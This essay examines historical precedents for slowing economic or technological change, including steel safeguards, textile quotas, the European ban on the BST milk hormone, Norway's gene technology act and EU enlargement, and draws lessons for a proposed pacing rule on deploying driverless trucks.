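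The industry welcomed that extension but described its situation as "even worse than it was 6 years ago", according to Agence Europe's *EU extends steel safeguard measure* (2024). The industry could still have been adjusting, since a company can modernise its mills while a worldwide glut pushes prices down. But it is hard to see what evidence would have led the Commission to conclude that the industry was not adjusting.

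The safeguard expired on 30 June 2026, as WTO rules required, but a tougher measure replaced it the next day, so steel importers had no break. According to the European Commission's *New EU safeguards on steel imports from third countries*, the new measure cuts the duty-free quotas by about 47 per cent compared with 2024 and doubles the duty on imports above them to 50 per cent. Crowell & Moring's *EU Steel Overcapacity Regulation* (2026), a law firm's note, calls the measure permanent. Chambers' *Steel still standing* reports that the standards of evidence for safeguards don't apply to it because it rests on a different legal basis.

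### The textile quotas

Textile quotas lasted far longer. Kaplan dates continuous American protection from 1956. In 1961 the main trading countries agreed on a one-year Short-Term Arrangement for cotton textiles. A five-year Long-Term Arrangement followed in 1962, and governments renewed it until 1973. The Multifibre Arrangement then extended the limits to wool and synthetic fibres from 1974 to 1994. Each agreement had an end date, and governments negotiated wider successors to the early ones before they expired.

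A ten-year phase-out of textile quotas began in 1995. Importing countries had to free products that made up 16 per cent of their 1990 textile imports at the start, another 17 per cent in 1998 and another 18 per cent in 2002. That left 49 per cent for the last day, 1 January 2005. Countries could choose which products to free first, and they mostly chose ones that they had never restricted, so most of the quotas that had any effect ended together despite the gradual schedule.

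Chinese clothing exports then rose so fast that within a year both the EU and the United States had negotiated new limits with China. The EU's limits lasted until the end of 2007 and the American limits until the end of 2008. Nearly five decades of protection had not prepared the industry for open competition. Kaplan found that the quotas had not increased investment in textiles or clothing. American clothing manufacturers employed roughly 900,000 people in 1990 and roughly 250,000 in 2005, so most of the job losses came before the quotas ended. Many workers who might otherwise have lost their jobs at 40 did stay in the trade until retirement, which is a real benefit, though shoppers paid for it in higher prices.

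### The milk hormone

Bovine somatotropin, or BST, is a hormone that cows produce naturally. In the 1980s several companies learned to make it in genetically modified bacteria, and injecting it raised a cow's milk yield by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. This was awkward for Europe, which had introduced milk quotas in 1984 because its farmers produced too much. A farmer with a quota of 600,000 litres needed 100 cows if each gave 6,000 litres. If the hormone raised the yield by 12 per cent, he needed about 89. He could not sell more milk, and his neighbours would have to use the hormone too to keep their costs down.

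Companies that wanted to sell a veterinary medicine had to show that it was safe, effective and of consistent quality. Some members of the European Parliament, farmers' groups and consumer organisations proposed a fourth test of the product's social and economic effects, known as the "fourth hurdle". They argued that farmers and taxpayers would bear the costs of a product that nobody needed. Manufacturers replied that no company would spend years on trials if politicians could then refuse the product because it worked too well. In 1991 the Commission said it would normally follow scientific advice, but reserved the right to take other Community policies into account.

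The fourth hurdle never became a general requirement, but the Council of member states' ministers applied something like it to BST. It banned the hormone temporarily in 1990 and kept extending the ban. One of its reasons for extending the ban to the end of 1993 was that officials still had to study whether the hormone was consistent with other Community policies. BioWorld reported that the EU's committee on veterinary medicines approved Monsanto's version in 1993. The ministers then extended the ban to the end of 1999, but allowed limited use on farms for testing.

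By 1999 the argument for the ban had changed. The Commission's scientists had studied mastitis, a painful udder infection, and other disorders in treated cows. Reuters (1999) reported that the Commission wanted to renew the ban on grounds of animal welfare. A second committee had warned in March of a potential risk to public health, according to CORDIS's *BST-usage causes public health concern*. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 17 December 1999* (1999) made the ban permanent, and it is still in force.

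The ministers used the time to learn about the hormone, but they did not make its approval depend on any preparation by dairy farmers, so farmers could not have ended the delay by adjusting. The temporary ban began largely because of an economic worry and became permanent for a different reason, which may well have been a good one.

The American delay was much shorter. The Food and Drug Administration approved the hormone in November 1993, and Congress barred sales for 90 days after approval while the administration studied the likely effects. Monsanto began selling the hormone in February 1994. Whatever the study found, extending the delay would have required another law, and no dairy farmer could have reorganised a farm in three winter months.

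The Office of Technology Assessment had by then been studying the hormone for years. Its 1986 report on the future of American agriculture forecast that with new technologies, including BST, the average cow would give nearly 25,000 pounds of milk a year by 2000, about twice as much as in 1982. Without them, it forecast less than 16,000 pounds. The actual figure was about 18,200, much closer to the lower forecast. The hormone spread less than many people had expected, and in 2007 farmers were giving it to about 17 per cent of American dairy cows.

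The office also expected dairy farms to become fewer and larger, and they did. The United States had about 193,000 farms with milk cows in 1990 and about 105,000 in 2000. BST can't have been the main cause, since most of these farms never used it and small dairy farms were also disappearing in Europe, where it was illegal. In a 1991 report on the dairy industry, the office expected the hormone to speed up an existing trend, which was more accurate than the fear that it would ruin the family farm by itself. Europe's ban protected cows from the hormone's side effects but did not save small farms from their other difficulties. Similarly, a slower rollout of driverless trucks would not protect drivers from a recession in freight.

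### Norway's test of benefit to society

Norway has had a version of the fourth hurdle in law for more than thirty years. The Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Gene Technology Act* (1993) requires that genetically modified organisms be produced and used in an "ethically justifiable and socially acceptable manner", in line with sustainable development and without harm to health or the environment. Officials may approve a release into the environment only if it poses no risk of such harm, and they must give considerable weight to whether it will benefit society and promote sustainable development.

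Officials could not apply those words directly, so the country's biotechnology advisory board turned them into questions, and the government later put a similar list into its regulations. The questions about benefit to society are whether there is a need for the product, whether it would help solve a problem in society, and whether it is significantly better than existing products. They also cover whether it would create jobs, especially in rural areas, and whether it would cause problems for existing production that ought to continue. The sustainability questions include effects on biodiversity, energy use and the distribution of benefits between rich and poor countries. Applicants must submit their own assessment, according to the Norwegian Environment Agency's *Required documentation*, and may have to investigate and report the effects during and after a release.

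These questions are sensible, and an AI regulator could easily adapt most of them. But they don't produce a decision, because the list has no rule for how many rural jobs would outweigh a small loss of biodiversity. It was also unclear how much weight the answers should carry. The Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board considered whether a lack of benefit could justify refusing an otherwise safe product, or whether a large benefit could justify accepting a little more risk. The wording of the act supports the first reading, since it requires officials to give the matter considerable weight.

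Norway has approved very few genetically modified products. The Genetic Literacy Project, an advocacy site that supports genetic engineering, counts two, one of them an ornamental purple carnation. Norway has prohibited several types of modified maize and oilseed rape that were legal in the EU. Some were resistant to a herbicide that Norway restricts, and members of the advisory board thought it wrong to import crops that other countries had grown with it. Such decisions depended more on ethics and environmental risk than on whether Norwegian farmers could adjust. Norwegian shoppers and farmers had also shown little interest in modified food, which gave companies little reason to apply, so it is difficult to tell how much the law itself limited approvals.

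The law was written before gene editing, which can make small changes that might also occur naturally. The Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board (2019) proposed replacing its single standard with three tiers. For the smallest changes, developers would only have to notify the authorities. Changes within a species would get a faster assessment, and transfers of genes between species would get a full one. A government committee that reported in 2023 was divided about how far to relax the rules. Norway may not be able to decide this alone, because it belongs to the European Economic Area. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic engineering, notes that Norway has committed to following the EU if the EU changes its definition of a genetically modified organism.

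The tiers are the part of the Norwegian debate most relevant to pacing. The original act required a company to answer questions about global justice even if it wanted to change only one letter of a potato's DNA. A pacing rule would likewise lose support if it required a full study of employment before a haulage firm could use AI to plan its routes, because the study would be out of proportion to the change.

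### The European Union's capacity to absorb new members

In June 1993, at a summit in Copenhagen, EU leaders set conditions for central and eastern European countries that wanted to join. Applicants needed stable democratic institutions, a working market economy and the ability to apply EU law. The leaders said another important consideration was "the Union's capacity to absorb new members, while maintaining the momentum of European integration". Of the four precedents, this comes closest to naming adaptive capacity as a condition of change.

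The Commission had raised this concern before the wording existed. In 1976 it advised caution on Greece's application because the Community had not yet absorbed its previous enlargement, according to the Centre for European Reform's *Absorption capacity*. The member states went ahead anyway, and Greece joined in 1981.

The term came from economics. According to the Institut Delors' *The EU's Integration Capacity* (2025), it first meant a country's ability to make use of capital from abroad, and the EU used it to justify limiting subsidies to 4 per cent of the recipient's national output. An official could check whether a payment exceeded that limit, but the version used for enlargement contained no number to check against.

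EU leaders began to argue about how to define the union's absorption capacity in 2006, after French and Dutch voters had rejected a European constitution and while the EU was negotiating with Turkey. The Austrian chancellor, Wolfgang Schüssel, wanted "a definition and an objective assessment" and "not vague phrases", according to Agence Europe's *Final text no longer describes EU absorption capacity as accession criterion*. The leaders disagreed about whether absorption capacity was a criterion for accession, and the president of the Commission reassured the candidates that they faced no new criteria.

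The European Commission answered in November 2006 in a special report attached to its *Enlargement Strategy and Main Challenges 2006*. It preferred the term "integration capacity" and said that the EU's institutions, common policies and budget had to keep working as the EU grew. It proposed to assess how each accession would affect all three, but set no threshold beyond which the EU could not admit new members. The European Parliament's *Report on the Commission's Communication on the Enlargement Strategy and Main Challenges* called the Commission's treatment of the institutions superficial.

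Critics suspected that the vagueness was useful to governments that disliked a particular applicant. They could always say that the Union was not ready, because a candidate can reform its own courts but not the EU's voting rules. Barysch (2006), an economist at the Centre for European Reform, added that the concept covered only the burden of new members and not what they would contribute. The same criticism would apply to a pacing rule based on the number of displaced drivers but not the lives saved on the roads.

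France provided some evidence for the charge. In 2005 it amended its constitution to require a referendum before any new country could join the EU, but exempted Bulgaria, Romania and Croatia. The EU's capacity does not explain why voters had to approve Turkey and not Romania. But some of the concern about capacity was probably sincere, because Turkey had about 70 million people and would have had far more votes and a far larger claim on the budget than Croatia.

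The ten countries that joined in 2004 together had about 74 million people, slightly more than Turkey, and the EU did prepare for them. The Treaty of Nice, in force from 2003, redistributed votes to make room for them. The Parliament's report described that treaty as an inadequate basis for admitting any country after Bulgaria and Romania, which joined in 2007. The Treaty of Lisbon changed the voting rules again in 2009, and Croatia joined in 2013. The EU's institutions therefore used some of the time to adapt, though nobody measured whether they had adapted enough.

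The 2004 enlargement also included a much more precise delay. Existing members could keep out workers from eight of the new countries for two years, then for another three if they notified the Commission, and for a final two if their labour markets faced serious disturbance or the threat of it. Britain, Ireland and Sweden opened their labour markets at once. A study for the British government had predicted 5,000 to 13,000 net arrivals a year, partly on the assumption that Germany would open too. Germany kept its restrictions, which increased the pressure on Britain, where several hundred thousand people registered to work within three years.

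Germany and Austria used all seven years and opened their labour markets on 1 May 2011. They could hardly have waited longer, because that would have required a change to the accession treaty, which Poland and the other new members could have vetoed.

### Comparing the precedents

| | What officials measured | Who decided | Trigger | Did the delay end? | Did people use the time to adjust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
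| Trade safeguards | Imports, sales, output, productivity, profits, jobs | National governments, subject to WTO challenge | Serious injury, with no number | Usually, but a tougher measure replaced the EU's steel limits | Sometimes, but rarely because of the safeguard |
| Textile quotas | Mainly imports | Importing countries, by negotiation | No fixed level | In 2005, after nearly five decades | Very little |
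| BST in the EU | Effects on cows, people and farm policy | National ministers | None | No, it became a permanent ban | For research, not for preparing farms |
| BST in the US | Likely effects, in one study | Congress | A date | Yes, after 90 days | There was too little time |
| Norway's act | Risk, benefit, sustainability and ethics | The government, with a board's advice | None | It set no end date | It required no adjustment |
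| EU enlargement | Institutions, policies and budget | All member states, unanimously | None | For 13 countries since 2004 | Partly, through new treaties |

None of these laws had a numerical trigger. Legislators may have found it hard to justify a specific threshold, such as 60 per cent rather than 55, or they may have wanted to keep their discretion. Politicians still made the decision and could ignore the measurements. Between 1975 and 2001, American presidents refused protection in 14 of the 33 cases in which the commission had found serious injury.

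When officials measured anything, they measured harm in much more detail than adjustment. The WTO agreement lists signs of injury, such as sales, profits and jobs, but none of recovery, so the Commission could report that steel was adjusting while steelmakers complained that things were getting worse. The share of displaced drivers who are back in comparable work would be a better measure than any these laws used, because it measures adjustment directly.

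The 60 per cent rule also creates a problem that the safeguards agreement avoids. An industry that fails to adjust is supposed to lose its protection after four years under the agreement, but the rule keeps deployment blocked when displaced drivers do badly, which protects the drivers who still have jobs. A union that represented only working drivers would then gain from poor retraining, much as firms gain from failing to recover before an antidumping review. Displaced drivers have good reason to find work, so the risk comes mainly from those who run the retraining and those who report its results.

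Deadlines held best when the people waiting for restrictions to end could enforce them. Polish workers had a government with a veto, while textile exporters in poor countries had to bargain for decades with much richer customers. Foreign steelmakers could rely on the eight-year limit but could not stop the EU from passing a different law. Haulage firms waiting for permits would be better placed than any foreign exporter, because their owners could lobby, vote and go to court. If a pacing rule for trucks failed, it would probably be because it allowed them too early. Where the main beneficiaries are patients or future customers, who are less organised than haulage firms, the greater worry is that restrictions would last too long, as the textile quotas did.
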